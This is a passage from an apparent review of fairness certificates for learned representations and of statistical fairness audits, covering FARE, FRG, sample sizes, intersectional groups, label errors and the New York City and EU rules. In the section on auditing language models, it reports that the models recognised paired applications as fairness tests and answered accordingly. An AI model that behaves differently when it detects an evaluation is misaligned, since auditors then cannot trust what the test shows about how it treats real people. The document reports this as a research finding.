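| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 2.9 points | 6.7 points |
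| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 4.9 points | 19.1 points |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | 13.8 points |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

In this test, a developer who wanted a certificate below 10 points could have used the balanced setting with 3 cells, which was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate setting. When accuracy had priority, going from 3 to 50 cells reduced the measured gap but more than doubled the certificate. Part of the increase is probably real, because more cells let an attacker sort people more finely. The rest comes from greater statistical uncertainty, because each cell contains fewer people. The published figures don't separate the two.

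Sorting people into cells loses information even when the method gives no weight to fairness. Classifiers trained on the most accurate FARE representation were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the original data, and doubling the amount of data did not change this.

The trade-off was worse when Jovanović and colleagues used Health representations for five new tasks. For representations whose measured gap was at most 20 points, the certificates ranged from 48 to 73 points. When the measured gap had to be at most 5 points, three tasks had certificates of 12 points, but their accuracy was about 4 to 5 percentage points lower. The guarantee carries over to new tasks because it depends only on the cells and the groups, but a tree built for one task may not keep the information another task needs.

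The 95% confidence applies to one tree chosen in advance. If a developer certifies 100 trees on the same people and publishes the one with the lowest certificate, that certificate is low partly by chance. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 100 would correct this and raise the certificates only moderately.

### Normalizing flows

Balunović and colleagues' earlier method, Fair Normalizing Flows, keeps more detail about each person. A normalizing flow is a reversible neural network, and the developer can calculate exactly how much it stretches or compresses the space around each point. If the developer knows how common each kind of record is in each group, this calculation gives the density of the resulting vectors in each group. The best attacker guesses the group with the higher density at a given vector, and the developer can estimate that attacker's accuracy from a sample, with a confidence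 limit.

On Adult, this calculation put the best attacker's accuracy at no more than 61.1%, which allows a gap of 22 points. A trained attacker reached 59.6%, so the bound was tight. Income predictions were 84.4% accurate, compared with about 86% for the adversarial methods.

This method fails the third requirement because nobody knows the true densities of real records. Balunović and colleagues estimated them with another model. They prove that if each group's estimate is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation distance, the true worst gap is at most ε larger than the calculated one. Errors of 0.05 in each group would raise the bound from 22 points to 32. They acknowledge that the size of these errors often can't be computed.

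The original problem therefore moves from the attacker to the density model. If the density model misses a pattern that distinguishes the groups, the "best" attacker calculated from it will miss that pattern too. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could oversee density estimation, but warn that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored, especially for data with many features.

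### Choosing the threshold in advance

FARE builds a representation and then calculates how unfair its use could be. A user may prefer to choose a limit first. FRG, the method Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, lets the user specify both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level.

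1. Set aside 10% of the training data.
2. Use the rest to train an encoder, keeping an estimate of the worst gap below the user's threshold.
3. Fix the encoder and train a network to predict the protected attribute from its vectors.
4. Apply this network to the people set aside, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the gap its predictions produce.
5. Release the encoder if the limit is below the threshold. Otherwise report that no solution was found.

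FRG runs the final test only once, because testing one encoder after another on the same people would eventually let an unfair one through by chance.

The theorem behind FRG assumes that the network in step 3 is the best possible attacker. In practice, Luo and colleagues approximate that attacker with a trained network, and they list this among their assumptions. Suppose the threshold is 8 points and the trained attacker produces a gap of 3 points, with an upper confidence limit of 6. FRG releases the encoder, but a different attacker might produce a gap of 20. The confidence limit covers the sampling error in one attacker's score, not the possibility that a stronger attacker exists. This is also the central weakness of a failed probe. FRG still improves on the usual practice because it uses a new attacker, tests it on people it has not seen and reports a margin of error.

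Unequal group sizes can also hide a leak from the trained attacker, as in the earlier example of tweets with a distinctive mark. In Adult, about 67% of people are men. Suppose a vector takes one value for 60% of women and 32% of men. An attacker trained to minimize errors still guesses "man" for everyone, so the test finds no gap, or a gap of about 7 percentage points if it uses the attacker's predicted probabilities. A bank that approved only people with that value would produce a gap of 28 points. Weighting the two groups equally when training the attacker would avoid this problem.

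Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult, Health and Californian census data, with sex or marital status as the attribute. They trained each method on 20 random samples and required 90% confidence. FRG found a solution at least 90% of the time and kept the gap below the threshold in at least 90% of trials, including when the later classifier was trained to predict the attribute. Several methods without such a test, including that of Madras and colleagues, often exceeded the threshold on new people after meeting it on validation data.

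These results are encouraging, but 20 trials are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would still fail at most twice in 20 trials about one time in five. The later classifiers were also neural networks of the same general kind as the attacker in FRG's own test, so the experiments may have missed leakage that other kinds of classifiers could exploit.

FARE also kept within the thresholds, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted, and FRG usually predicted the task better. The comparison is not quite even, because FARE's certificates are larger partly because they cover every possible attacker. Strict limits also made FRG's predictions worse. On Adult, with a threshold of 3.5 points and 99% confidence, the best representation predicted income with an AUC of only 0.59, and more cautious settings gave 0.50,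 which is chance.

### A guarantee that needs no attacker

An earlier version of FRG, described in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), avoided the assumption about the attacker. It limited the mutual information between the vectors and the attribute, which limits the gap for every classifier. For a threshold of 20 points on Adult, it allowed mutual information of only about 0.0044, less than 1% of what it would take to identify everyone's sex.

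The true mutual information is too hard to compute, so the researchers used a larger quantity that they could estimate, which made the rule even stricter. The resulting representations kept the gap near zero but predicted income poorly. The researchers then relaxed the rule to make it practical. For a threshold of 8 points, they allowed an estimated value of 0.32, more than 70 times what the strict rule allowed for 20 points. They state that this version no longer has the formal guarantee. It kept the measured gap below 8 points in at least 90% of trials, but this result again covers only the classifiers they tried.

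### Large pretrained models

Recent fairness work on large pretrained models mostly reports measurements instead of certificates. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds gradient reversal to the pretraining of a model for tables of data. Across 132 tasks, this improved demographic parity and equalized odds while accuracy remained competitive. The evidence that the model's vectors lack the protected attribute comes from probes. *FairSplit* reduced the gap between men and women from 23.0 to 9.5 points when a fine-tuned image model predicted whether people were at least 30. This result is for one classifier, and another could have a larger gap.

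*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) issues certificates that large encoders of brain recordings leak an attribute. Proving a leak is much easier than ruling one out, because one successful attacker is enough. The paper also proves that limits on how well someone can identify individuals from the vectors don't necessarily limit how well they can infer an attribute, so a privacy guarantee about identity can't replace a fairness certificate.

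FARE's procedure works for any encoder with a limited number of outputs, so a developer could sort a pretrained model's vectors into clusters, release only each person's cluster and certify the result. Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary clustering on the Californian census data. The certificates were valid but much worse than those for the decision tree, because the clustering did not use group membership. Clustering would also discard most of the detail that makes pretrained vectors useful. Rounding each number in a vector to "high" or "low" keeps more detail, but 20 such numbers give over a million possible cells, and few datasets have enough people in each cell to estimate the groups' shares.

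### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the protected attribute that the developer tested, so a certificate for sex gives no assurance about race, or about Black women in particular. For several groups, FARE certifies every pair (six pairs for four groups) and divides the error allowance among the pairs. The smallest groups will have the widest confidence limits.

The certificate also covers only one criterion, demographic parity. Jovanović and colleagues can certify equalized odds by running the procedure separately for people with each outcome, but this requires labels and applies only to that task. On the Health dataset, these certificates became especially loose at high accuracy. When base rates differ between groups, equal approval rates make some errors unavoidable. A certificate for demographic parity does not limit these errors, and Parikh and colleagues note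 that they may all fall on one group.

A small difference can also hide a large ratio. In *FairLens* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and text, one model's rate of adverse outcomes in healthcare scenarios was 0.1% for Asian people and 0.9% for Black people. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the second rate is nine times the first. FARE's cell counts could provide a separate limit on ratios. In the worked example, cell c differs most between the groups, and the confidence limits imply that it is at most about 1.8 times as common in group 1 as in group 0. No decision based on the cells can favour group 1 by a larger ratio, and the limits on favouring group 0 are lower.

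Finally, the stated confidence assumes that the people in the developer's samples are drawn at random from the population on which others will use the representation. The certificate does not cover a bank that has different applicants or combines the cells with its own data. Even a one-year gap can matter, since FARE's results were somewhat worse when Jovanović and colleagues trained it on 2015 census data and tested it on 2016 data.

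## Which analyses would support a claim of fairness

The evidence developers need depends on the claim they want to make. The table lists four claims about a representation Z and the classifiers built on it, from weakest to strongest. Each claim needs a named criterion, such as equal false negative rates, and a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
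|---|---|---|
| This classifier is fair on this population | Its decisions on a representative sample, with confidence intervals for the gaps that lie inside the accepted limit | A gap clearly above the limit |
| Accurate classifiers built on Z will be fair on this population | The same audit of many accurate classifiers, covering the methods and tasks that users will choose | One accurate classifier with a gap clearly above the limit |
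| Every classifier built on Z will be fair on this population | A certificate, calculated within each outcome class if the claim concerns error rates | An attacker that predicts the group too well |
| Every classifier built on Z will be fair on new populations | A certificate, plus a justified limit on how much the new populations differ | One such population in which some classifier exceeds the limit |

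A failed probe is not enough to establish any of these claims, but a successful one can refute the third. Developers should therefore train several kinds of fresh attacker, even when they expect to rely on other evidence. Audits of trained classifiers can support the second claim but cannot prove it, because a user may build a classifier that nobody audited.

### Auditing decisions by group

An audit of decisions should report counts and rates for each group as well as the gap, because a gap can close just because one group does worse. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) keeps the sign of the gap so readers can tell which group is at a disadvantage.

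Which error rate matters most depends on the decision. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) compares several clinical uses. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary tests and tired staff, so the paper gives priority to gaps between groups in the rate of missed cases. For a score that predicts death in hospital, false positives matter more than they do for sepsis, because they can prompt premature conversations about the goals of care.

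False negative rates take more data than selection rates because only people with a positive outcome count. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₀/s₀ + v₁/s₁) / d²,

where s₀ and s₁ are the groups' shares of the sample. For false negative rates, v is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the group's base rate.

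Suppose a classifier misses 20% of positive cases in group 0 and 25% in group 1, a gap of 5 percentage points. Group 1 makes up 10% of the population, and the base rate of positive cases is 20% in group 0 and 10% in group 1.

| How the auditor samples | Group 0 (positive cases) | Group 1 (positive cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 55,500 (11,100) | 6,200 (620) | 61,700 |
| With the most efficient mix of groups | 6,400 (1,270) | 9,700 (970) | 16,100 |

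Sampling more of the minority cuts the total by almost three quarters. But the audit still needs about 590 positive cases from group 1, however many people the auditor samples from group 0. With 50 positive cases from group 1, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more.

Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they cannot calculate a false negative rate from ordinary personnel records. One solution is to give the same work test to a random sample of applicants, whatever the software recommends.

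Failing to find a significant gap does not show that a classifier is fair. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, recommend choosing an acceptable range for the gap in advance and claiming fairness only if the gap's 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. In the example above, showing that the gap is below 5 points would take about 1,100 positive cases from each group if both true rates were 20%, and about 2,300 if they were 20% and 22%.

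Watson and colleagues applied their method to a published model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. Of the 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients in the study, only 11.2% had a recurrence, and the model missed 7.3% of those, which implies about 16 missed cases among non-White patients and 18 among White patients. Even if the two groups' miss rates were identical, the 90% interval for their ratio would run from about 0.58 to 1.7, far outside the accepted range of 0.80 to 1.25. The 90% interval for their difference would extend only 3.9 percentage points on each side of zero. Auditors therefore need to choose between ratios and differences before they see the results.

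### Intersecting groups

Each additional attribute divides the sample further. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups. A sample of 100,000 people would average 39 people per group, and about four positive cases if the base rate were 10%. Collecting 590 positive cases from every group would take about 15 million people.

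The problem appears with far fewer groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an example audit with 2,571 applicants, 17 of whom are Native American women. The software selects seven of these women, so their selection rate is 79% of the rate for white men, just below the federal 80% guideline. Selecting one more would have raised the figure to 90%.

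Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If software rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group about 6% of the time by chance, so even rejecting all four is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for groups of different sizes.

The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a classifier should be at least 70% accurate for every group, and it is right about 12 of the 20 people in one group. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist" who presumes the classifier is fair and accepts this result, because the true accuracy could be as high as 78%. Their "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and rejects the result, because the accuracy could be as low as 42%. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data on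 small groups, while the optimist's rule makes it easier to pass with little data.

Himmelreich and colleagues also criticise a measure from Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. If the limit on this product is 0.01, a classifier could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

### Errors in the labels

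An audit can also go wrong by assigning people to the wrong groups. Random errors usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose two equally large groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the auditor mislabels 15% of each group at random. The measured gap falls from 20 points to 14.

Labelling errors related to the decision can instead enlarge the measured gap. Suppose an auditor infers race from dialect, which is how the tweets Elazar and Goldberg used were labelled for race. Half of the Black applicants write in a dialect that the auditor recognises. The classifier approves 20% of these applicants and 60% of everyone else, so the true approval rates are 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. The auditor counts the other Black applicants as white and reports rates of 20% and 60%, a gap of 40 percentage points instead of 20.

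This kind of label also affects probes. If an encoder removes dialect, a probe trained on these labels could fail while the representation still reveals race through something else, such as an address.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018) inferred race from location in mortgage data. Assigning people to a group when their probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally overstated the gap between groups, by an amount that depended strongly on the threshold. Weighting people by the probabilities tended to understate the gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that such proxies generally cannot determine the true gap without strong assumptions. Collecting true labels for some people partly solves this problem. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected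 Features* (2023) calculates bounds on the gap by combining inferred labels for 150,000 people with true labels for 1,500 of them.

Errors in the outcome label can hide unfairness. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that used predicted health costs as a stand-in for patients' health needs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software gave them lower scores than it gave equally ill white patients, and its overall accuracy did not reveal the disparity.

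An auditor can calculate how much label error would change the conclusion. Suppose a hiring classifier's recorded false negative rate is 20% in both groups, but managers wrongly rated a quarter of the good workers in group 1 as poor. If the classifier learned from those ratings and rejects 80% of the misrated workers, its true false negative rate in group 1 is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. The auditor would miss a 15-point gap between the groups.

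### How an audit's design affects its result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how much an audit's form matters when language models make decisions. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five models 40,726 requests for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

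None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study.

To find out what the audit could detect, the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings.

| Planted gap (rank positions) | Measured gap | 95% interval |
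|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The largest ranking penalty in the aid study was 0.067 positions, which this part of the audit could not have detected reliably. With more hiring data, the researchers ruled out a penalty of that size for Black job applicants, but they could not rule it out for lending or triage.

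In the audit, the models gave candidates equal ranks every time their applications were identical except for a hobby or a name suggesting race. When asked, the models usually described these requests as fairness tests, so such comparisons reveal little about how they treat real applicants. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of race or gender in standardised terms. However, the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear, so this part of the evidence does not fully support the study's title.

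The researchers also found a mistake in one of their own checks, which had paired the Black names with weaker applications. Rewording the instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. This kind of comparison takes little effort, and every audit that compares groups should include one.

Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts, so their null results may not apply to a company that gives the model details about itself. Karvonen and Marks had found small gaps with simple prompts, but gaps of up to 11 points once they added details about the employer.

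Borderline results can change even when the questions stay the same. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits with different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision. Of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark of 0.05, 6 changed, and none of the other 43 did.

### What regulators test

New York City's audits look at decisions and scores. For software that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. This is done for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor can leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, but must still publish its size and selection rate. In the city's example, 3 of the 14 combined categories are small enough to leave out.

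The rules do not require error rates. A commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit ignores whether scores are valid. For software that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group above the overall median, which can miss large gaps among top candidates. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, but the standard deviation is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. An employer who interviews only people at least 20 points above the median would choose 2.3% of the first group and 0.6% of the second.

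According to guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors may not use inferred race or sex, and the city sets no specific standard for statistical significance. The city's law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found significant gaps in enforcement. It also describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

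The EU AI Act puts more emphasis on data. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). It also requires an examination of the data for possible biases (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). A 2026 amendment postponed the main deadline for many high-risk systems, including those for hiring, to December 2, 2027, but left these duties unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

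Neither New York's audit rules nor the wording of Article 10 requires a probe of a model's internal vectors. But if an employer trains a classifier on a supplier's vectors, those vectors seem to be part of the training data, so the employer may need the supplier's help to examine them for bias.

### Decisions or representations?

If one organisation controls both the vectors and the decisions, it should usually concentrate on the decisions, which it can measure and correct directly. Cerrato and colleagues point out that adjusting a finished classifier's decisions is provably optimal when the developer may use each person's group. In Roy and colleagues' tests on synthetic patients, choosing a separate cutoff for each group reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Separate cutoffs let the organisation see what it is changing, though they may be unlawful in some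 settings.

This argument fails when a supplier does not know who will use its vectors, because it cannot audit its customers' classifiers in advance. Many customers will be too small to audit their own. An employer with 50 suitable applicants from a minority group would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting a 5-point gap in false negative rates. The supplier may have data on thousands of such applicants, so work on the representation could protect people whom no later audit would cover.

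The supplier still needs a certificate to promise anything about every user. If it cannot get a useful one, it could keep the vectors private and sell only predictions for tasks it has audited. Customers would lose flexibility, but the supplier would need evidence only for the first claim in the table.

### An illustrative audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A recruitment company turns job applications into vectors of 256 numbers and sells them to employers. For one year it gives all 40,000 applicants a work test, whatever its software recommends. The people who mark the test cannot see the applicants' names. Applicants state their own sex and race. The company uses half of the applicants for training and the other half for testing. In the testing half, 1,200 of the 6,000 women and 3,500 of the 14,000 men pass the work test.

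Before looking at the results, the company chooses equalized odds as its criterion and sets a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between groups in each error rate. It audits a classifier built with the settings it recommends, then 60 others of the kinds its customers build, all nearly as accurate as the first. It also trains five kinds of attacker and obtains data from an employer in another city.

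| Analysis | Result | Gap (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, recommended classifier | Women 22%, men 20% | 2.0 points (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| False positives, recommended classifier | Women 9%, men 10% | −1.0 points (−1.8 to −0.2) |
| Selection rates, recommended classifier | Women 22.8%, men 27.5% | −4.7 points (−5.8 to −3.6) |
| False negatives, Black women compared with all men | 17 of 60 (28%), 20% | 8.3 points (−1.3 to 18.0) |
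| False negatives, 60 other classifiers | Largest gap 2.6 points | Below 6.9 points for all 60, after correction |
| Best attacker, everyone | 64% balanced accuracy | Some rule gives about 28 points |
| Best attacker, people who pass the test | 63% balanced accuracy | Some rule gives about 26 points |
| False negatives, employer in another city | Women 42 of 150 (28%), men 80 of 400 (20%) | 8.0 points (1.1 to 14.9) |

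The recommended classifier meets the company's limit for both error rates. It does not satisfy demographic parity, which the company decided against using as its criterion because women and men passed the test at different rates. The other 60 classifiers all had small measured gaps, but the sample is too small to show that every one is within 5 points.

The attackers refute any claim that the vectors are safe for every use. The result from the other city suggests that even the recommended classifier may exceed the limit there, and the sample of Black women is too small to settle whether it exceeds the limit for them. The work test could itself be biased, so the company should describe its results in terms of passing the test and avoid claims about who would be good at the job. It would be entitled to write:

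"Among applicants like those we tested, our recommended classifier's error rates in predicting who would pass our work test differed by less than 5 percentage points between women and men. We have not shown this for Black women, other classifiers, other tasks or other populations. An employer could use these vectors to discriminate by sex."
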